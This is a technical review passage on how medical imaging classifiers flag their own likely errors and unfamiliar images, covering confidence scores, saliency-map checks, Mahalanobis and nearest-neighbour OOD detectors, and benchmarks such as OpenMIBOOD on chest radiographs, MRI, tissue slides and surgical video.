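A program could also predict the scanner from an exam's pixels and defer the exam when the prediction contradicts the header. In the liver audit, classifiers identified which of the three scanners had produced an exam with 96% to 97% accuracy, but nobody in the audit tested them for this purpose. At that accuracy, the program would wrongly defer three or four of every 100 exams with correct headers. It would also need examples from every scanner on the list, whereas learned detectors of unfamiliar images need only examples of familiar ones.

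## Confidence scores on chest radiographs from new hospitals

When an AI model moves to a new hospital, the scanners, the patients and the way staff position them can all change. A provenance rule would defer every image because nobody has tested the model there, so the hospital would get no use from it. A confidence trigger would let the hospital use the model on many of those images if confidence scores were high for correct outputs and low for wrong ones, even at an untested site.

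Chest radiographs are useful for testing this because several hospitals have published large labelled collections. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on radiographs from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested both networks on 21,834 NIH radiographs from patients held out of training, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network judged each radiograph for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 decisions in total.

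### One edema in 121

Both networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings that Stanford also labelled. It rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi on the ten findings that the team could evaluate there. The rise was probably because panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

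The thresholds came from NIH data, and they transferred badly.

| Finding | Network and new hospital | Sensitivity at the NIH | Sensitivity at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
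| Fibrosis (scarring) | ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

Radiologists found edema on 121 of the Stanford radiographs. DenseNet-121 flagged one of them, and the transformer flagged none. At its NIH sensitivity, DenseNet-121 would have flagged about 51. Edema is often a sign of a failing heart and can need treatment within hours. The study used stored images and harmed nobody, but a clinic that relied on DenseNet-121 would have given 120 patients a negative result for edema. Some might still have seen a doctor quickly because the network flagged something else. For the others, the error would have gone unnoticed unless a deferral rule caught it.

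Different labelling could explain part of the drop, since the Stanford panel may have counted milder cases, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. DenseNet-121 made 480 positive calls at Stanford, and 473 of them were for six other findings, so it flagged edema on at most seven of 720 radiographs. Its edema scores were almost always below the threshold. Across all findings, it missed 55% of those present at the NIH, 66% in Hanoi and 70% at Stanford.

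As with the mammography update, such a shift can move a score out of the range in which a confidence trigger defers, this time towards a missed disease. Chapagai and colleagues measured the margin in log-odds, as ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t)), where p is the score and t the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a patient with edema scores 0.45 on an NIH machine. Her margin is +0.65, and the system correctly reports edema. If images from the new hospital lower every log-odds by 1.5, her score drops to 0.15 and her margin to −0.85, so the system misses the edema. A rule that defers every margin smaller than 0.7 in absolute value would have sent the correct result to a radiologist but not the incorrect one.

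A rule that checked the site would have deferred all 720 Stanford radiographs, along with the 821 decisions that DenseNet-121 got wrong on them and the 4,939 it got right. A narrower rule, such as one that checked the view, might not have deferred any. Where Stanford recorded the view, 84% of the radiographs were taken from front to back, compared with 38% at the NIH, but the training data contained both views, and a list of accepted views would have included both.

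The hospital also couldn't safely use the score alignment that worked for mammograms, because it holds the share of positive calls constant. Edema was present on 2.2% of the NIH test radiographs and 16.8% of Stanford's. If the network had flagged 3% of NIH radiographs, alignment would make it flag about 22 at Stanford and miss at least 99 of the 121 patients with edema. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a labelled local sample, which is more work but doesn't assume that edema is equally common at both sites.

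### What the margin caught

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the margin separated right decisions from wrong ones. These are its failure-detection AUROCs.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive calls, DenseNet-121 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Positive calls, ViT-B/16 | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Negative calls, DenseNet-121 | 0.830 | 0.697 | 0.842 |
| Negative calls, ViT-B/16 | 0.817 | 0.585 | 0.814 |

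For positive calls, the margin was modestly useful everywhere and not clearly less useful outside the NIH. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 made 1,160 positive calls, 656 of them wrong. Deferring the less confident half caught about 412 of the wrong calls, compared with 328 expected from deferring half at random, but it also deferred about 168 correct calls. About 244 of the remaining calls were still wrong, which lowered the share of wrong calls from 0.566 to 0.421.

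The margin looks much better at finding missed disease, with AUROCs above 0.8 at two of the three sites. Part of this is because most negative calls concern findings that are plainly absent, with scores far below the threshold, and any sensible confidence score would rank those calls as safe. If the margins of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, deferring the least confident fifth of negative calls would catch about two-thirds of the misses at the NIH and in Hanoi. At Stanford, where the networks missed almost all the edema, it would catch about 40% for DenseNet-121 and under 30% for the transformer. Deferring a random fifth would catch 20%.

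Deferring a fifth of the decisions also means deferring at least one decision on a far larger share of the radiographs. In Hanoi, there would be nearly 7,000 deferrals on 3,000 radiographs. Unless these were heavily concentrated on a few patients, a radiologist would still have to open most of the images.

### Heat maps as a second check

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the radiograph to show which areas contributed most to the network's answer. It is meant to help a reader notice when the network relied on the wrong area. To let software check for this, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. They call this ratio enrichment. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated in the chest than in the rest of the image.

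The heat maps were not very accurate to begin with. On findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of DenseNet-121's maps and 38.1% of the transformer's. Other radiologists, asked to mark one representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Enrichment was a worse error signal than the margin. For DenseNet-121's positive calls, its failure-detection AUROC was no better than chance at the NIH (0.484) and Stanford (0.487), and reached 0.618 in Hanoi. The team then fitted an error detector on NIH data from the margin and one other confidence score, with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment never raised the AUROC by more than 0.008, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. For DenseNet-121's positive calls in Hanoi, adding it lowered the AUROC by 0.023.

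The loss in Hanoi came from a weight with the wrong sign. At the NIH, among positive calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heat were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector treated them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such calls were more often right, but the detector still treated them as less reliable.

The mix of findings probably explains most of this reversal. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to useless at both sites. But some findings produce more concentrated heat than others, and the network gets different findings wrong at different hospitals. At the NIH, cardiomegaly had the most concentrated heat, yet only about a third of the cardiomegaly calls were right, slightly below the average there. In Hanoi, the network flagged infiltration (a loose term for hazy shadowing) 195 times, with some of the most diffuse maps. Only 58 radiographs showed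 it, so at least 137 of those calls were wrong. A group of mostly wrong calls with diffuse maps is enough to make diffuse heat look like a sign of error. When the team refitted the detector with Hanoi labels, the weight turned positive, but the detector still was not clearly better at catching wrong positive calls.

The way these maps are calculated also gives reason to expect little from them. DenseNet-121 computes the evidence for a finding in each cell of a 10 × 10 grid over the image and averages the cells to get its score. The usual heat map shows the positive cells before averaging, so it only rearranges evidence that the score already contains. A confident false positive has strong evidence somewhere in the image, and in these data that evidence was usually in the chest, as it is for a true positive.

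For missed findings, the maps carried some information, but in reverse. Concentrated heat with a score below the threshold suggested a near miss, though the margin already captured most of this. Refitting with local labels gained 0.024 to 0.052 in three cases, but Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with local labels should first use them to set its thresholds, and the edema result supports this. They did not test whether radiologists could do better by looking at the maps themselves.

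### How the other scores work

The margin is one of several confidence scores, and others might do better. The oldest baseline, maximum softmax probability, is the largest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the network's raw outputs, called logits. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence score is 0.67.

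Entropy depends on all the class probabilities, not just the largest. A model can give its top class a probability of 0.6 on two images, with the remaining 0.4 on one other class for the first image and split evenly between two others for the second. Maximum softmax scores these images equally, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits, so entropy ranks the second as less certain. With only two classes, as in the Dutch study, both scores rank images in the same order.

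The Dutch team also tried Monte Carlo dropout, whose repeated runs can be combined in more than one way. If two runs give a disease probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy of the mean probability is 1 bit, but the average of the two runs' entropies is 0.47 bits. The difference measures how much the runs disagree.

Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered copies of an image, such as mirrored or shifted ones. The software can average the predictions or treat disagreement between them as a warning. Chapagai and colleagues used disagreement as the warning, comparing the predictions for each radiograph and its mirror image. For positive calls, this did worse than the margin in five of six combinations of network and site, and slightly better for DenseNet-121 at Stanford (0.616 against 0.607).

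ConfidNet is a separate network trained to predict, from the classifier's internal features, the probability the classifier gave to the *true* class. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to "healthy" and 0.1 to "pneumonia", and the patient has pneumonia. The maximum softmax score is 0.9, but ConfidNet's training target for this image is 0.1, so if it learns well, it will give low scores to similar mistakes. However, the labelled mistakes it has to learn from come from the old hospital.

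### Two benchmarks that softmax survived

In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including 26,684 chest radiographs labelled for shadows that suggest pneumonia. Apart from one set of tissue images, training and test data came from the same sources. No method consistently beat maximum softmax, including in repeat tests with two other network designs. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, made the classifier more accurate but no more consistent at detecting its own errors. Even when the threshold was set to flag 20% of correct predictions as errors, maximum softmax missed a high proportion of the actual errors on most datasets.

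Bungert and colleagues added distribution shifts in 2023. For chest radiographs, they pooled three public collections (NIH, Stanford and MIMIC) and held out either the NIH or the Stanford images to imitate a new hospital. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Score | No shift | Corrupted images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Entropy | 15.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
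| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged softmax | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |

The AURC of maximum softmax was 7.8 points higher at a new hospital, where the best alternative in the table was one point lower than maximum softmax. AURC rises both when the classifier makes more errors and when the score ranks them less well, so the increase does not prove that confidence became less informative. In the newer study, the margin's AUROC for positive calls changed only modestly, which suggests that much of the increase came from extra errors.

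The small advantage of Monte Carlo dropout was inconsistent, because it helped on brightened radiographs and hurt on darkened ones. To decide whether to use it, a hospital would need to know in advance whether its images were brighter or darker than the training images, and it could then correct the brightness instead.

### Gains and their absence in late 2026

Reported gains from newer methods are mostly small. *SpatialUQ* (2026) derives uncertainty from the spatial consistency of a model's output, without retraining the model or using its internal features. On NIH chest radiographs with a DenseNet-121, deferring 1,091 images (4.3% of the test set) caught 640 errors, about a tenth of the total. The model had misread 59% of the deferred images, compared with about 25% of all images. Catching three-tenths of the errors would take about 3,700 deferrals, nearly half of them on images that the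 model had read correctly. *SpatialUQ* advises against relying on the score under severe shift or for small lesions such as nodules, which include some of the cases where a hospital would most want help.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a classifier's AUC on endoscopy images fell from 0.994 to 0.723 when the image resolution changed. Ensemble entropy gave the best trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but its area under the curve (0.786) was only slightly higher than that of a single model's softmax (0.779), and the ensemble made up for little of the performance lost in the shift.

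Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, offer an explanation for one family of disappointments. They studied scores that check whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as slight blur, noise or a rotation of two degrees. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits. If a change to the image moves the logits by Δ, a rival class can overtake the predicted one only if

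Δ_rival − Δ_predicted ≥ γ.

An image with a large gap rarely changes its label, and the clean output already includes the gap. The check therefore adds information only if wrong predictions move more than right ones *with the same gap*. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515).

Most of their images were everyday photographs, but one dataset contained retinal scans. On the scans, the consistency score had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.778 for maximum softmax. The convolutional networks were right on 62% to 65% of the scans but kept their answer under 91% to 93% of the small changes, so many of their wrong answers never changed. The rotation had no effect on these tiny images, which slightly inflates the stability figure. Averaging predictions over altered views worked better than measuring their disagreement, and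 on one set of photographs it beat maximum softmax by 0.939 to 0.920. Consistency also helped on photographs with added noise, where the softmax was misleading, but the gain did not extend to kinds of shift that the method had not been fitted on.

The most reliable improvement has so far been tested only on photographs, not medical images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combine maximum softmax with a distance in feature space. Their distance measures only the part of the features that softmax leaves out, unlike the plain distance that Gogulapati tried without success. The combination equalled or beat softmax in 382 of 385 shifted test conditions. The average gains were small, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on one network and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on the one where softmax ranked errors worst. If gains do grow as softmax gets worse, a radiograph classifier with an AUROC near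 0.65 could improve more. But Shin and Kim say the method cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class. The benign-looking malignant lesions from New York fit that description, and perhaps many of the false positives in Hanoi do too.

None of these scores can be used with some newer products. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that the systems it studied return a verdict in words, with no number to set a threshold on, and that the verdict depends partly on how the user phrased the question. A hospital could still apply an input trigger to such a system, or compare its verdict with another model's.

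### A network that recognized the hospital

A confidence score can also fail because the network has learned the wrong thing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled radiographs from the NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new radiographs from the same two hospitals combined and 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.

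The pooled AUC of 0.931 was mostly an artefact of combining the two hospitals' data. Within Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and within the NIH it was 0.733. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have had a pooled AUC of 0.861. A version of the network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital.

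To test whether prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance let the network score higher on the two hospitals by relying more on which hospital an image came from and less on signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

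A confidence trigger is poorly suited to detecting this, because the cue makes the network more certain. Suppose a shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. It implies a 91% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence and about 20% at the NIH's. A network that has learned both rates might then be used at a third hospital whose images resemble the NIH's but whose patients are as sick as Mount Sinai's. It would report 20% when the correct figure was 91%, and with an operating point of 50% it would clear the patient by a wide margin.

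A provenance rule would block that patient's radiograph, because the third hospital is not on the list. It would not prevent the same problem inside Mount Sinai. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable radiographs, against 32.8% in the emergency department). A network told the two departments apart on all 6,254 test images. If the hospital moved a Fujifilm machine to a ward, the machine type would wrongly suggest a lower risk of pneumonia, but the maker, the machine model and the hospital would all still be on the list. The rule would have to treat "Fujifilm on a ward" as a new combination, and somebody would first have to realize that the combination mattered. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images by hand.

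Comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC inside each hospital tests whether a network relies on such a cue, which neither trigger measures. The comparison needs no images from new hospitals, so the drop from 0.931 pooled to 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital would have been visible before anyone used the network outside the two hospitals that supplied its training images.

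## Detecting images unlike the training data

A provenance rule depends on the image header, which can be wrong. *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2023) mentions a public collection of chest radiographs in which the creators found images of other body parts, included because of incorrect DICOM tags. A chest classifier given an image of a knee still returns a probability for every lung disease it covers, and some of these can be high. If a hospital uses the classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first, the knee image could delay the diagnosis of a patient with a collapsed lung.

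A program that examines the pixels could stop the knee image. Images unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a program that looks for them is an OOD detector. With a threshold on its score, the detector becomes an input trigger. Detectors are usually judged by detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Wollek and colleagues mixed chest radiographs with radiographs of hands, arms and other body parts. Their chest classifier alone did no better than chance at telling them apart (AUROC 0.5). Two detectors that used the size of the classifier's outputs reached about 0.73 and 0.72, and one that measured distance between features reached 0.982.

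### Measuring distance between features

The detector takes an image's features from one layer of a neural network (384 numbers in a small vision transformer) and measures how far they are from the features of the training images.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for the training images. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

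Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The formula becomes D² = z₁²/4 + z₂². The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 from the centre in ordinary distance, but D is 2 for the first point (D² = 16/4 = 4) and 4 for the second (D² = 16). Among the training images, a value of 4 is fairly common for the first feature and very rare for the second.

D also depends on the correlation between features. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, they are usually high together or low together. An image at (1.5, 1.5) has a D of 1.6, while one at (1.5, −1.5) has a D of 4.7. A check on each feature separately would pass both images.

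The last step is to choose the score above which the system defers. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) suggests the 95th percentile of the scores on familiar images. In the first example, if the features follow bell curves, this threshold is a D of about 2.45, so the system would accept the image at (4, 0) and defer the one at (0, 4). By construction, this threshold also defers 5% of ordinary images. If 10 misrouted knee radiographs arrive among 10,000 chest radiographs, a detector that catches all 10 will also defer about 500 chest radiographs. At the 99th percentile, it would defer about 100 chest radiographs but might miss some of the knee radiographs.

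For classifiers, developers often compute a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one. The covariance matrix Σ can be difficult to estimate. With 384 features, it has 73,920 distinct entries, but one training set that Di Salvo and colleagues used had only 1,535 images.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the features form a single cluster around each average. Suppose half the training images have a value of −3 on some feature and the other half +3. An image with a value of 0 is at the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although no training image is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by measuring how far the new image is from its k-th closest training image, which is 3 in this example. Using the fifth or fiftieth closest image rather than the closest keeps one odd training image from making similar odd images look normal. Woodland,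 Patel and colleagues (2024) found in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nearest-neighbour distance worked far better than Mahalanobis distance on features whose dimensionality had not been reduced, taken from networks that outline the liver.

Another kind of detector learns from examples of what it should reject. Wollek and colleagues gave their classifier an output for each of 14 diseases and one for "no finding", then trained it on chest radiographs and on outlier images to which none of the 15 labels applied. The system accepts an image only if at least one output is high enough. Its detection AUROC was 0.999 when the outliers were images of other body parts and everyday photographs. It was 0.913 when the only outliers were photographs, which is useful for a developer who has no misrouted radiographs to train on.

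### OpenMIBOOD

Knee images are easy to tell from chest images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on harder cases as well, using 14 datasets in three groups that differ from the training data to varying degrees. All the detectors work on an already trained model without retraining it.

| | Tissue slides | Keyhole surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Find dividing cells | Name the instrument in view | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition |
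| Same content, different image | Other slide scanners | Smoke in the picture | Another MRI sequence; a withheld scanner |
| Near | Other cancers, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations, some on pigs | Strokes, brain tumours, CT instead of MRI |
| Far | Cervical cells; breast cells from needle samples | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | Heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues ranked the detectors on the near group, where they thought an undetected image was most likely to lead to a misdiagnosis. They then compared the results with those on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These are the average detection AUROCs for the near groups.

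| Detector | Medical images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers (MDSEns) | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Features and outputs combined (ViM) | 0.807 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.716 | 0.711 |
| Scaled activations (SCALE) | 0.597 | 0.814 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.532 | 0.760 |

The detectors ranked differently on photographs and medical images. SCALE was the best of the 24 on photographs but mediocre on medical images, while Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on photographs. A hospital that chose a detector from the photograph results would probably choose badly. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which would make their features cluster more tightly, but they leave the question open.

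MDSEns, which had the winning score of 0.961, combines distances from every layer. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the weights on a sample that included unfamiliar images from the same datasets as the test, which may have raised the score. A hospital could not fit weights this way for a scanner it has not yet bought. Most of the near datasets also came from different equipment, so a detector could do well by recognizing the equipment alone. The detector's AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for five groups of tumour slides, but only 0.715 and 0.738 for the other two, which were human cancers that the same institute had scanned on the same equipment as the training slides.

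Results for single datasets, from the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, vary even more.

| Change in the images | Mahalanobis, all layers | Mahalanobis, one late layer | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: other slide scanners | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| Surgery: medium smoke | 0.457 | 0.383 | 0.238 |
| Surgery: robotic instruments in pigs | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.346 |
| Brain MRI: withheld Siemens scanner | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.545 |
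| Brain MRI: patients with strokes | 0.985 | 0.947 | 0.633 |

Softmax did worse than chance on some of these because the model was more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. The surgical model gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on the robotic instruments in pigs. Most of those instruments were close to the graspers in feature space.

The supplement also shows how many familiar images each detector would defer if it were set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. (The main paper words the measure differently, but the percentages all correspond to whole numbers of familiar test images, which fits this reading.) For the withheld Siemens machine, nearest-neighbour distance would defer 25 of 181 familiar scans, late-layer Mahalanobis distance 40, and softmax 157. For the slide scanners, late-layer Mahalanobis distance would defer 88%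 of the familiar images, which makes it useless as a trigger. A rule that checked the header would have caught every scan from the withheld machine and deferred none of the others, since the researchers used the scans' metadata to identify the scanner. When the header records the change, reading it is better than relying on an OOD detector.

### Blind spots shared with the diagnostic model

Detectors that use the diagnostic model's own features can miss changes that are obvious to a person, such as smoke. All but two of the 24 detectors had an AUROC below 0.53 for medium smoke. The model was trained to name instruments, and the smoke was often in parts of the picture without any. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the model's features therefore contained little information about the smoke. They expect that the features of a model trained to recognize organs would have reflected it more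 strongly.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They describe training as minimizing

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the image, z the features, y the diagnosis and I the amount of information that one variable carries about another. Storing information in the features has a cost, which is worth paying only if the information helps predict the diagnosis. If every training image is a chest radiograph, the fact that an image is a chest radiograph doesn't help to predict any disease, so perfect training would discard it. The detector would then have nothing with which to recognize a knee. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a similar account and predicts the most severe loss where the images within each class look alike.

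Real networks do not compress this thoroughly. If they did, Mahalanobis distance would not have separated images of hands from images of chests. But the theory does fit the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, which could easily have kept information about the hospital because the hospital predicted the disease.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated the problem with photographs. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. In networks trained on ImageNet, they found that even a classifier trained directly on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images made errors, so no distance measure using those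 features could have separated the images perfectly. Using only the most informative features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of outlier worked less well for others, so developers cannot choose them in advance without knowing what the outliers will be.

One remedy is to take the features from a different network. Di Salvo and colleagues used a general-purpose vision transformer that they did not train on medical labels, and tested it on the same tissue slides. When the slide scanner changed, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.926 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.909, compared with 0.586 and 0.580 on the diagnostic model's features. The two networks also differ in design, which may explain part of the gain. Their own method, MaRS, trains a small network to reconstruct familiar features and applies Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction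 errors. It raised the average over five tests only slightly, from 0.853 to 0.860.

A general-purpose network has trouble detecting new classes within a field. In another test, Di Salvo and colleagues treated skin lesions that do not arise from pigment cells as familiar, and pigment-cell lesions, which include melanoma, as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.572 and MaRS 0.592, so neither method would help much if a classifier had not been trained on melanoma images. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across several fields. Nearest-neighbour distance in a general-purpose network had a false-positive rate of 0.9% for images from outside the field and 79.7% for new classes within it.

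They therefore propose two stages. The first uses the general network and rejects images that are further from the training set than 99% of training images are. The second applies another detector to the features of the diagnostic network. This makes sense for a hospital that is concerned about both knee images and rare diseases, though the second stage still can't detect a rare disease if the diagnostic network gives it the same features as a common one.

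### Training on known outliers

Some unfamiliar images can be predicted, such as an abdominal scan sent from a hospital's image archive to a program that outlines lung tumours, or a scan showing a blood clot in the lung, which the program may outline as a tumour. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes RF-Deep, a detector for such cases. The outlining program first marks suspected tumours. RF-Deep then cuts out four cubes around them, 128 millimetres on each side, and extracts 1,488 features from each. A random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees, estimates how likely each cube is to come from an unsuitable scan. RF-Deep averages the four estimates to score the scan.

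The table compares RF-Deep with a Mahalanobis detector that used the same features but was trained without outliers. It shows the share of unsuitable CT scans that each detector would accept if its threshold were set to accept 95% of lung cancer scans.

| Detector | Blood clot in the lung | Chest, no COVID-19 | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 38.4% | 49.3% | 23.3% | 34.3% |
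| Mahalanobis distance | 45.1% | 58.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| RF-Deep | 15.2% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| RF-Deep, this kind of outlier held out | 25.7% | 43.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Mahalanobis distance was enough to reject abdominal scans, but it did worse than softmax on chest diseases other than lung cancer. Only training on outliers brought a large improvement for those diseases. RF-Deep, which is trained this way, detected blood clots with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.873 for Mahalanobis distance. As few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 outliers gave an average AUROC above 0.9, so collecting enough examples is realistic.

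The last row is the fairest test of how RF-Deep handles unfamiliar outliers, because it trained only on the three kinds other than the one being tested. It still rejected abdominal scans almost perfectly, but it accepted 43.2% of the COVID-negative chest scans, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes the softmax result.

In about a tenth of the unsuitable scans, the program marked no tumour, so RF-Deep had no region to crop. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating the lack of a marked tumour as a warning. That is sensible when planning treatment for patients with a confirmed tumour, but in screening, where most people have no tumour, it would defer almost everyone.

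The familiar test scans came from GE and Siemens machines, although the outlining program had been fine-tuned only on Siemens scans. It outlined tumours about equally well on both. A detector that deferred every GE scan as unfamiliar would have needlessly deferred many that the program outlined well. Distance from the training data does not measure how a difference affects the model's output, which determines whether the difference matters.

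### An unfamiliar image or a wrong answer

Jaeger and colleagues object to scoring detectors only on how well they find unfamiliar images. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 images, 100 of them from a new scanner, and the model is wrong on 10% of the new scanner's images and 6% of the rest. A detector that defers exactly the 100 images from the new scanner finds every unfamiliar image but catches only 10 of the model's 64 errors.

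| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, accepted | 846 | 54 |
| Unfamiliar, deferred | 90 | 10 |

The detector identifies images unlike the training data with an AUROC of 1. But the model was right on 90 of the 100 deferred cases, and the system accepted 54 of the model's 64 errors. Deferral therefore lowered the error rate only from 6.4% across all cases to 6.0% among accepted ones. The detector's AUROC for identifying wrong answers is 0.53. A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.75 on that task would catch about 21 errors with the same 100 deferrals, if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

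If the model were wrong on 60 of the 100 images from the new scanner, the same detector would catch 60 of 114 errors, which would be hard to match with a confidence trigger. The detector's AUROC would still be 1. Whether to use the detector depends on the model's error rate on unfamiliar images, which detection AUROC does not measure.

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured both targets on the same images. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound classifiers on images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar ones. They tested 16 detectors on two network designs, and the results given here are for one of them, ResNet18.

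| | Detecting the ruler or annotation | Detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, maximum softmax | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin, Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Breast, maximum softmax | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast, Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Softmax could hardly detect the rulers, but it detected wrong answers better than Mahalanobis distance did. On breast images, Mahalanobis distance detected annotations well but was nearly useless for detecting errors. None of the four error-detection scores is impressive, and on skin images the two methods' scores are close.

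Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found the same split in fetal ultrasound. They trained 160 models, five for each combination of four classification tasks and eight uncertainty methods, and used each model's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images. The clinical task was to tell whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, thighbone or chest. The other three were to identify the scanner, the type of ultrasound image and the mother's body-mass group.

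The scanner classifiers were the best detectors for almost every method when the images came from another hospital or from cheaper scanners in Africa. They had learned to respond to texture and noise, which differ between machines. When the images showed other parts of the fetus, the anatomy classifiers were much better on one dataset. They were slightly worse than the scanner classifiers on another, perhaps because some of that dataset's images came from different probes.

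Wong and colleagues then let the anatomy classifier abstain according to each model's uncertainty. Using the scanner classifiers' uncertainty worked less well than using the anatomy classifier's own, although the scanner classifiers had been very good at detecting foreign images. An image from another scanner is often still easy to recognize as a brain. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by its OOD detection when the aim is to monitor whether a clinic's images have changed, and by how well the classifier performs when abstaining with it when the aim is to decide which patients' images go to a clinician.

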